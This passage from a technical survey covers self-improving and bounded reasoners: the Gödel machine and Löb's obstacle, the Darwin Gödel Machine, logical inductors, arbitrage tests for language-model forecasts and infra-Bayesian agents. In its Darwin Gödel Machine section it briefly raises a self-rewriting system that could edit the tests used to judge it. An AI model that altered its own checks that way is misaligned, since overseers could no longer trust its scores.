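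Language models weaken the guarantee further, because they propose only a few candidates. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) applied Levin tree search to a model's reasoning steps, and the bound held only for solutions among the steps the model had sampled. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had models write at most five programs per task and kept the one that did best on held-out examples. With 200 examples, the best model found an exact test for whether a 100-digit number is prime, but it did no better than chance on a task based on the cryptographic function SHA-256. Levin search eventually finds any program that solves the problem, whereas this method works only if one of the five samples is a good program, and nobody knows in advance how likely that is.

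## The Gödel machine

Levin search and AIXItl each have a fixed core, a rule for dividing time among programs or for searching through proofs, so they can never remove the enormous constant factors that come with it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine without a fixed core. It can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides about rewrites, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

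The Gödel machine uses proof instead of testing. Levin search can run a candidate program and check its answer, but an agent that collects reward over its whole life would use up that life fully testing one way of behaving. A proof can establish the result of the test without running it.

### The software and its axioms

The initial software consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher, which share the computing time. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, even AIXItl. A utility function expresses the machine's goal as a formula, such as the expected total reward from now until the end of its life.

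The proof searcher starts from a list of axioms, which Schmidhuber sorts into six groups.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | The instruction counter goes up by one unless the program jumps |
| Reward | Rewards for inputs, and the costs of computing and acting | The total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
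| Environment | Which inputs may follow which outputs | The inputs follow some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of bit strings | The standard laws of probability |
| Initial state | The contents of the memory at the start, including the software itself | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The expected sum of rewards |

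The software thus contains a complete description of itself. This is possible because a program can print its own text.

The searcher uses a version of Levin search to test "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs. A short program can write a long proof, so this can be much faster than searching the proofs directly. A proof technique can only write lines that follow from the axioms and earlier lines, except that it may also read part of the machine's memory and record the contents as a theorem. This is allowed because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

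### The target theorem

A proof technique also writes a candidate program that would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs this program once it has proved a statement of the following form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

utility if the machine runs the candidate at time t₁ > utility if it keeps its current software at time t₁.

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, because checking the theorem and switching programs take time. If the proof arrives too late for t₁, the machine discards it.

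Suppose a machine has a million steps left, spends half of them on its solver and earns one coin for every 100 steps of the solver's work. Without any rewrite it will earn 5,000 coins. A candidate rewrite would cut the work per coin to 80 steps and take 1,000 steps to install, which gives about 6,240 coins. To prove the target theorem, the machine must show that installing this rewrite now is better than keeping its current software and continuing the search, which might find a routine that needs only 50 steps per coin. Proving that 6,240 exceeds 5,000 is therefore not enough.

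If the candidate keeps the proof searcher, the machine can still install the better routine later, so it loses little by switching now. Another candidate might delete the searcher and give all the time to the solver, which would earn almost 12,500 coins. Before running that candidate, the machine has to prove that no later discovery would be worth more.

### Why the optimality theorem has a short proof

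Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to every rewrite that the machine makes in this way. If the utility function can be written as a formula and the axioms do not contradict one another, running the candidate has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one.

The proof of the optimality theorem takes one paragraph because the target theorem already contains the conclusion. At time t₁ the machine either runs the candidate or continues its search, and continuing includes every other candidate that the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of those were better, the machine could not have proved the target theorem. The hard part is proving a target theorem in a particular case, and the optimality theorem does not make that easier.

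A rewrite is therefore "globally optimal" only relative to what the machine's own searcher would otherwise find, not to the best possible program.

The theorem also requires the axioms to be true of the real hardware and environment, as well as consistent. Suppose the axioms state that a lever always pays one coin, but the lever is broken. The axioms do not contradict one another, and the machine can prove that it should press the lever forever, which earns nothing. If the machine records a missing payment as a theorem, it creates a contradiction, and contradictory axioms prove every statement, including every target theorem. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine would use probabilities throughout, since an unexpected observation does not contradict a prediction made with less than certainty.

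### What happens when no gain is provable

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Suppose the solver is AIXItl, which begins with an extremely long preparation, and the environment gives the maximum reward for repeatedly pressing a working lever. A short proof then shows that the machine should abandon the preparation and start pressing.

In other environments the machine can never prove a target theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and the statement that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. A real machine must also ignore rewrites whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. If it finds no proof, it runs its initial solver for its whole lifetime, more slowly than it would if the solver didn't share the computer with the proof searcher. The theorem does not guarantee that this solver performs well.

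Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much either when no proof exists. But engineers constantly make changes they cannot prove are improvements. They have built nearly all existing software by testing such changes and keeping the ones that seem to work.

### The cost of proofs and the choice of axioms

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. One reason is how long the initial proof search could take. With the 73 instructions of OOPS, there are about 1.8 × 10³⁷ possible proof techniques of 20 instructions, twice the length of OOPS's Towers of Hanoi program. A computer that tried a billion billion every second would need almost 600 billion years to try them all. The machine can speed up its searcher later, but it has to find the first such rewrite with the original searcher. Schmidhuber proposed adding useful theorems to the axioms from the start but left open which ones.

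Writing the axioms is a separate difficulty, and more computing power does not help with it. A computer's hardware has a precise specification, so the hardware axioms are long but manageable. Nobody has a similar specification of the world outside the computer. Schmidhuber lists several possible assumptions about that world, from completely predictable environments to environments that could follow any computable probability distribution.

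Strong assumptions about the environment make proofs easier but are likely to be false. Under weak assumptions, a Gödel machine can prove little because, as with AIXI, any given policy does better than any given rival in some computable environment. A machine that treats all of these environments as possible must weight them to prove that a new policy is better, and its decisions then depend on the prior, as AIXI's do.

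### Löb's theorem and successors

The machine faces a logical obstacle even with perfect axioms and unlimited time. Suppose it considers replacing its proof searcher with a slightly faster one that uses the same axioms. Schmidhuber expected such rewrites to be among the easier ones to justify, since doubling the speed of a subroutine is surely worth the few steps the rewrite takes. But the new searcher will make further rewrites, and the machine has to show that these will be good too. The natural argument is that the new searcher only makes rewrites it has proved useful, and that whatever it proves is true.

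The machine cannot prove the last part. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system of axioms proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it also proves S. If S is "0 = 1", a system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent system cannot prove that conditional. Therefore, no consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove that all its own theorems are true.

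Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013 for agents that build their own successors. An agent can justify a successor with weaker axioms. If T₁ consists of the axioms T₀ plus the statement that everything T₀ proves is true, an agent that uses T₁ can rely on one that uses T₀. Repeating this step gives T₂, T₃ and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ could have a hundred generations of successors, each with weaker axioms than the last, but the hundredth could not justify another of the same kind.

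Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that careless ways around the obstacle create a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that someone will press the button, so it can safely leave the task to the successor. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

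Schmidhuber argues that the target theorem also protects against destructive later rewrites. The theorem compares two options and counts everything that follows from each, so a proof that one rewrite is good also covers all the rewrites it leads to. This is correct if the machine has such a proof, but Löb's theorem limits which proofs exist. The lever example avoids this problem because the new software only presses the lever and proves nothing further, and because no alternative could earn more than the maximum. Neither reason applies to a rewrite that keeps a proof searcher running.

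The obstacle may not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that it does not, and sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties in their successors. But such agents give up the certainty that made the Gödel machine attractive. For example, if each rewrite independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that a hundred rewrites are all harmless is about 37%.

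### Steps towards an implementation

Bas Steunebrink, working in Schmidhuber's group, made the most serious attempt to build a Gödel machine. By 2011 he and Schmidhuber had built a virtual machine, a program that simulates a computer, to run the first implementation. Steunebrink described a later system, Sleight, in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*.

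Sleight runs programs that can inspect and change their own code, variables and call stack (the record of which procedures are in progress) while they run. It divides the computation into tiny blocks and lets a program interrupt itself between any two of them, which gave about 50 million opportunities per second on a desktop computer of the time. A program can break itself but cannot crash the virtual machine. Sleight can also run the parts that a Gödel machine needs, which are a solver, a proof searcher and a scheduler that divides the time between them.

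Steunebrink considered the problem of inspecting and changing a running program at any time solved. The harder part, still in progress in 2013, was giving the machine a formal description of how Sleight executes code, written inside a program that Sleight is executing. Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical obstacle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover itself, since they normally assume that what they reason about does not change. Steunebrink was not very optimistic that anyone could simply start such a machine and wait for it to become intelligent, and was also working on a different approach in which people teach and correct a growing system.

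### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Recent systems have kept the Gödel machine's name and self-rewriting but replaced proof with testing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the benefit of most changes cannot be proved in practice. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent or only confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and a second language model reads the records of that agent's failed tasks and proposes one improvement. The agent then edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even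 if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of being picked is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working descendants it has produced directly).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no descendants has a weight of 0.5. With four descendants, its weight falls to 0.1. A new agent that solves 20% of the tasks has a weight of 0.047, so it can still be selected. By giving weaker agents a chance, the DGM tries to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum, which Zhang and colleagues admit can happen without proofs. The ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark included two that scored lower than their parents.

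Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from public Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
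| SWE-bench, with the language model replaced by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The best SWE-bench agent could view and edit parts of a file instead of whole files. It also made several attempts at each task and used a language model to choose among them. It scored close to the 51% that the leading public human-designed agent achieved on the same 200 tasks. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, so the changes helped on more than one benchmark.

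The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Two simpler versions did worse, one in which the first agent made all the changes and another that kept only the latest working agent. But each cost about $10,000, so the comparison does not show which method would do best on the same budget.

Test scores are also noisy. An agent that solves half of all such tasks would usually score between 43% and 57% on a random sample of 200, and the range is wider on the smaller samples that the system used for most agents. Choosing the top scorer of 80 agents therefore favours lucky ones. This probably explains part of the chosen agent's drop from 38.0% to 30.7% on Polyglot, where the first agent's score hardly changed.

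### Which guarantee is lost

A Gödel machine proves that a rewrite is better, over the rest of the machine's life, than continuing the search, whereas the DGM scores a rewrite on 10 to 200 tasks. That score does not show that the change helps on other tasks, that it improves later rewrites, or that a better change was not about to follow. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving its own code, and their comparison with a version that did not improve its editor supports this over 80 rounds.

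The DGM also keeps a fixed core, which Schmidhuber wanted to eliminate. The agents cannot change the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmark. A Gödel machine can change its utility function, but only after proving that the change is better according to the existing one. A system that judged its rewrites by test scores and could also edit the tests would have no such protection.

Testing works for the DGM because a programming task can start again from the same files as often as necessary. A Gödel machine was meant for environments that cannot be restarted this way. Schmidhuber had used testing in the 1990s in the success-story algorithm, which undoes changes that do not speed up the collection of reward. He considered the Gödel machine far more powerful in theory.

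Several later systems relax other parts of the design:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the results of its whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This comes closer to the Gödel machine's concern with later rewrites, but it is still a statistical estimate.
- The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its tests along with its agents, but keeps the tests fixed for a period at a time.
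- Hyperagents, and the earlier Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure that makes the changes, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts. This restores more of the original self-reference, without the proofs.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) construct a program that simulates its own code and uses the result to choose modifications. They prove that no general method can decide whether a modification is an improvement. They also prove that their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine under a particular definition of equivalent rewrites, so the global optimality theorem applies to it too. The result applies to the formal program and not to existing language models, which in their view have only partial access to their own workings. They note that practical systems have all abandoned formal verification, and that self-improvement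 without outside feedback usually levels off after a few rounds.

### Cheaper formal proofs

Critics in the 2000s told Schmidhuber that computers could not prove difficult theorems without human help. This objection is now out of date, because language models write formal proofs that a computer can check. Experts used to write such proofs largely by hand, and verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took them about 20 person-years.

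Language models greatly reduce the computation needed for proof search, at least for statements about programs. A model can propose likely proofs and a simple checker can reject the invalid ones, so nobody has to go through 10³⁷ candidates. Because the checker guarantees the result, a Gödel machine could use such a model as its proof searcher without relying on the model to be correct. Verification projects also produce formal descriptions of chips and programming languages, the kind of hardware axioms that Steunebrink's system lacked.

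But such projects usually prove much simpler properties than a target theorem, such as that a program cannot crash with a memory error. A target theorem would have to show that a rewrite leads to more reward over the rest of the machine's life than continuing the search. For a rewrite that computes the same results in fewer steps, much of that proof may now be feasible. For a rewrite that changes how the machine acts, the proof needs axioms about the environment, and making proofs easier to find does not supply them. A faster prover also cannot overcome the obstacle from Löb's theorem, because the required proof does not exist.

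## Logical inductors

A Gödel machine does not rewrite itself until it has a proof, but most mathematical reasoning happens before anyone has one. A programmer can be almost sure, without a proof, that a program never crashes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that, while still searching for a proof, has to judge whether another program will cooperate. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences that a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted.

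Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. Its laws require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, every sentence implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of B. Obeying the laws exactly therefore requires knowing every mathematical truth, as the statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950.

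It is hard to compute sensible probabilities for mathematical sentences before they are proved or disproved. A program could give every sentence a probability of 0, search through all proofs, and switch to 1 whenever it proves a sentence. It would eventually be right, but its probabilities would contain no information about anything still unproved. Hutter and colleagues proposed a much better assignment in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can even approximate it.

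### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats probabilities as prices. Every sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 30% must buy or sell shares in that sentence at 30 cents. The market runs in rounds called days, and each day a "deductive process" publishes more theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

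A trader is a program that writes a rule each day for how many shares to buy or sell at each possible price. On day n it must finish within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. The rule must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the size of the trade.

The continuity of trading rules matters because of sentences such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth a dollar. Otherwise it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would therefore profit at every price. A continuous rule that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between, and the market price can be set there.

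A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit over time but its possible gains do not. Its possible gains and losses at any time are what its holdings would be worth, minus what it paid, under each assignment of truth values to sentences that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks a few dollars until the theorem appears, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, it pays five dollars. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least ten dollars, even if neither sentence can be proved.

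A market is a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, meaning that no polynomial-time trader exploits it. The criterion relaxes the standard set by an older argument for the laws of probability, according to which anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Under the older standard, a bookmaker can construct such bets by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. The criterion considers only efficient bookmakers and allows them limited winnings.

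### What the criterion implies

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many properties from this one condition, usually by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property.

Logical inductors are coherent in the limit. The price of every sentence converges, and the limits obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time.

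Under provability induction, if a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches one dollar as n grows, however long its proof takes to appear. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For a given input, the only proof may be to run the program, which could take millions of days. For large n, the market still gives a high probability to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n.

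Logical inductors also learn frequencies. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the probability they assign on day n to "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10%.

Logical inductors are also related to Solomonoff's universal prior M. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that the axioms do not constrain, and treats them as a sequence of unknown bits. The limiting price of any finite sequence is at least a fixed positive constant times its probability under M. By the log-loss argument for Bayesian mixtures, the total log loss of predictions from these prices exceeds M's by at most a fixed number of bits on any sequence.

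Logical inductors also learn to trust their own future probabilities. Roughly, if a logical inductor learns that it will later consider a sentence at least 95% likely, it considers the sentence at least 95% likely now. Löb's theorem prevents the Gödel machine from trusting its own proofs in the corresponding way.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm in the 2016 paper has four parts:

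1. List every possible trader by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trade. Trader number k starts on day k.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of one dollar, two dollars and so on. If a copy's order could lose more than it has left, scale the order down. A copy with one dollar that tries to buy four shares at 50 cents could lose two dollars, so it buys two shares.
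3. Add up the orders of all the copies, multiplying those of trader k with a budget of b dollars by 2^(−k−b). The total is the order of a single combined trader, the "trading firm".
4. Search for prices at which the firm's order for day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The firm's total gain is then always less than a dollar, so it does not exploit the market. No individual trader does either, because the budgets limit the total weighted losses of all the copies to two dollars. If one copy's gains were unlimited, the firm's would be too. Without the budgets, a bad trader's losses could cancel a good trader's gains indefinitely.

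### One sentence and two traders

Let the sentence be "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd", and let trader 1 buy 10 × (0.7 − p) shares at a price of p dollars, where a negative number means selling. On day 1 it is the only trader. At 50 cents it would buy two shares, and at 80 cents it would sell one. At 70 cents it would not trade, so 70 cents is the price for day 1.

On day 2, trader 2 joins with the rule 10 × (0.4 − p). The weights of each trader's copies add up to ½ for trader 1 and ¼ for trader 2.

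| Price | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Firm's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | buys 2 | sells 1 | buys 0.75 |
| 0.60 | buys 1 | sells 2 | none |
| 0.70 | none | sells 3 | sells 0.75 |
| 0.80 | sells 1 | sells 4 | sells 1.50 |

The new price is 60 cents. If the digit is odd, trader 1 gains 40 cents and trader 2 loses 80 cents. If it is even, trader 1 loses 60 cents and trader 2 gains $1.20. The weighted sum is zero in both cases. If trader 1 keeps losing on sentences of this kind, its copies run out of money one after another and the price moves towards 40 cents.

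The price of 60 cents is a fixed point of a procedure that adds the firm's order to the current price, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The procedure leaves a price of 60 cents unchanged, but at 50 cents it gives 0.50 + 0.75, which it reduces to 1. With many sentences, the procedure changes all the prices at once. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged, because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices. At those prices, for each sentence, the firm either does not trade, buys at a full dollar or sells at zero, and none of these can make a profit. The algorithm accepts an approximate fixed point because the exact one may involve irrational numbers.

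### The cost of running it

Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor is computable. The logical induction algorithm calculates each day's prices exactly in finite time. Only the limits of the prices are uncomputable, and they are limit computable because the daily prices converge to them.

The obstacle to running the algorithm is the amount of computation it needs, which Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify. The running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and tries possible prices, and the paper leaves that order open. They describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

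Some of the computation is unavoidable, because no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could calculate the day's price of the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" and know whether the sentence was true. It could then gain at least 50 cents per share every time. The continuity rule would not prevent this, because the trader would calculate the price in advance instead of reacting to it.

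The search for prices takes far more computation than this argument requires. Suppose the firm trades in ten sentences on day 20, and the search tries prices in steps of 2^(−20), about a millionth of a dollar. The search must check each of about 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, combinations of prices against up to 1,024 combinations of truth values.

A useful trader may also start extremely late. Suppose the program that recognises some pattern is 100 bits long. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to that length, so if the list is in order of length, the trader starts at around day 10³⁰. Until then, nothing in the algorithm makes the prices reflect the pattern.

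Even after a trader joins, its influence may be tiny. The firm gains less than one dollar, and the other copies together lose at most two dollars after weighting. The proof therefore only limits the gains of the copy of trader k with budget b to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of one dollar, the limit is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. For a trader numbered 10³⁰, the limit has about 3 × 10²⁹ digits.

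Levin search gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Here trader k gets a weight of 2^(−k), and k grows like 2^ℓ, so long programs are penalized much more heavily. The same proof also works with weights of 1/(k × (k + 1)), which would give trader 10³⁰ a weight of about 10^(−60). Garrabrant and colleagues write that they chose their definitions for clarity, not efficiency. A person could also put promising traders at the top of the list, but would then be supplying the knowledge themselves, as Schmidhuber did for OOPS.

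Better engineering cannot remove the last limit. Proposition 5.5.1 in the paper states that no computable function can say, for every provable sentence, by what day its price will have risen above, say, 99 cents for good. If one existed, we could use it to decide whether any sentence φ is provable:

- Search for a proof of φ. If one appears, the answer is yes.
- At the same time, look for a day on which the price of φ is lower than the function allows for a provable sentence. If one appears, the answer is no.

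No program can calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which a logical inductor's price for that sentence stays within that margin of its limit. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any sentence is provable in arithmetic, which no program can do. We would search for a proof while also checking smaller and smaller margins for evidence that the limit is below one dollar. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than one dollar. A fixed margin of one cent would not be enough, since the limit could be 99.9 cents. A low price may therefore mean that a sentence is unprovable or that the market has not yet raised the price of a provable one, and no general rule distinguishes the two.

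*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical induction does not estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, or set an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do.

### Code that runs the algorithm

Nobody appears to have run the algorithm on anything larger than a demonstration. The PyPI package *Logical induction in Python* implements it directly, and its author "prioritized simplicity over efficiency". The user supplies a trading algorithm with each update, so the program does not have to list all possible traders.

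After the first of two updates in the example on the package's page, the price of "the sky is blue" is 1 and the price of "the sky is blue or the sky is green" is 0, although the first sentence implies the second. The second update reverses the two prices. The criterion allows this because it does not restrict the prices on any finite number of days, so it guarantees little about a short run.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reducing the algorithm's computation by protecting the market only against faster traders, such as those that finish within a multiple of n² steps. They expect such inductors to be less capable but quicker. The restriction would not by itself shorten the search for prices.

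### Bounded inductive rationality

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer apply a similar idea to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, it chooses between a known payment and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. If the agent cannot predict the digits, it should learn to bet when the payment is below 0.5 and take the payment when it is above.

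Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent holds an auction in every round, and the highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so one that promises too much soon runs out of wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so the agent can test it again later. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces such markets to John Holland's classifier systems, in which simple rules bid for the right to act.

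This takes much less computation than searching for a fixed point. If the hypotheses run in time g(t), the agent can run in time g(t) multiplied by a function that grows as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that time g(t) alone is not enough.

The guarantees still hold only in the limit, and how long a better hypothesis takes to win depends heavily on the allowance. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(t × i²) in round t. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.5 and the tenth would reliably earn 0.6. The tenth cannot outbid the first until its wealth exceeds 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) also meets the conditions of the proof and reduces the wait to about 660 rounds, but the agent then tests bad hypotheses more often.

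Oesterheld and colleagues report no experiments. They list as open questions whether the theory can help build better real systems and whether it can be changed to give the coherence properties of logical inductors. Their agent considers only the current round's reward, so it does not plan.

### Arbitrage tests for language models

Another line of work applies the idea of a trader to existing language models. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ask a model for the probabilities of related events and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against its answers. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 in total and pays out at most $1.

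The ten checks cover relations such as negation, "and", "or" and conditional probability. Models with smaller violations generally had better Brier scores, which measure the squared error of forecasts, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. This is useful because consistency can be checked before the outcomes are known.

Paleka and colleagues also built ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model related questions and adjusts its answers until they agree. The adjusted answers did better on the checks it was optimised for, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast by reinforcement learning and then applied the same consistency checks. Violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but rose on the negation check.

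Recent language models still break the laws of probability, though often by small amounts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on sets of 14 related questions about share prices. The profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked. It was at least 0.1% in 48 of 100 cases and at least 1% in six.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) comes closest to a logical inductor with restricted traders. Each trader can bet on at most k related claims at a time. Checking answers against all such traders takes polynomial time for a fixed k, while checking that a whole set of answers is consistent is NP-complete. Dragonevskiy trained small language models with a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make from their answers. The profit available from negations fell about a hundredfold, but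 half the runs ended with uninformative answers. A model that gives every claim a probability of 50% leaves no profit from negations.

Adding a term that rewards calibration prevented this collapse without reducing accuracy. In a 7-billion-parameter model, however, almost perfect consistency came with almost complete confidence on most questions. A model that is certain that a claim is true and its negation false passes the consistency check even if the claim is false.

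These methods require much less than the logical induction criterion. They test a model against a small set of bets at one moment, whereas a logical inductor must not be exploitable by any efficient trader over unlimited time. Traders can also profit from its factual errors once proofs arrive, so it must learn what is true as well as avoid contradicting itself.

A correction that provably helps on average can still make an individual forecast worse. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.3. The nearest consistent pair is 0.8 and 0.2. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the forecast for the event itself becomes less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that such simple corrections can reduce accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues trained a second language model to read the reasoning behind related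 forecasts and revise them together, which improved both consistency and accuracy.

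## Infra-Bayesian agents

Guarantees for Bayesian agents such as AIXI usually depend on realisability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This assumption fails for an agent that is part of the world. A complete model of the world would include the agent itself, as well as people and machines that may compute more than it does, so running the model would take more computation than the agent has. The assumption fails even for AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, because all its hypotheses are computable and a world that contains AIXI is uncomputable.

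Without realisability, a Bayesian agent can stay confidently wrong. Suppose that in each round an agent can either take 0.4 coins or guess which side of a coin an opponent will show, winning one coin if it is right. Under every hypothesis the agent considers, the opponent shows heads at some fixed rate. But the opponent can predict the agent's guess and always shows the other side. The agent guesses whichever side has come up more often, so the two sides stay balanced, and the agent becomes ever more certain that the rate is 50%. It keeps guessing because it expects to win 0.5 coins a round on average, but it loses every time.

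In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes online as Diffractor) proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that do not need a complete model of their environment. The agent tries to learn properties of the environment that are simple enough to compute, such as "every other bit is a 0", and relies on those.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

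To a first approximation, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" contains every distribution with that property, whatever probabilities it assigns to the remaining bits. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, so its uncertainty about them is Knightian. It rates each policy by the lowest expected reward under any member and picks the policy with the highest rating, a rule called maximin. Theorists call whatever determines which member applies "nature".

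*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates such sets with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red from the second urn less than the same bet on the first, and likewise for black. No single prior explains both preferences, because the probabilities of red and black add up to one, so the two bets on an urn must be worth $100 together. If the agent allows any share of red between 40% and 60%, each bet on the second urn has a worst-case expected value of $40.

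In the calling game, the hypothesis "the opponent may show anything" gives a call a value of zero, so the agent takes the 0.4 coins. An agent with a source of randomness that nothing else can read or influence could do better by calling at random, which guarantees an average of 0.5 coins. Kosoy and Appel's 2020 theory does not assume that the agent has such a source.

### Affine measures and the update rule

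Sets of distributions are not enough for an agent that learns, because the worst case after an observation depends on what would have happened without it. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each distribution. An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. If f gives the total reward for each history, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the value of f under the a-measure is

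λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

An infradistribution Ψ is a set of a-measures, and its worst-case expectation of f is the lowest value that any member gives:

E_Ψ[f] = min over (λμ, b) in Ψ of λ × E_μ[f] + b.

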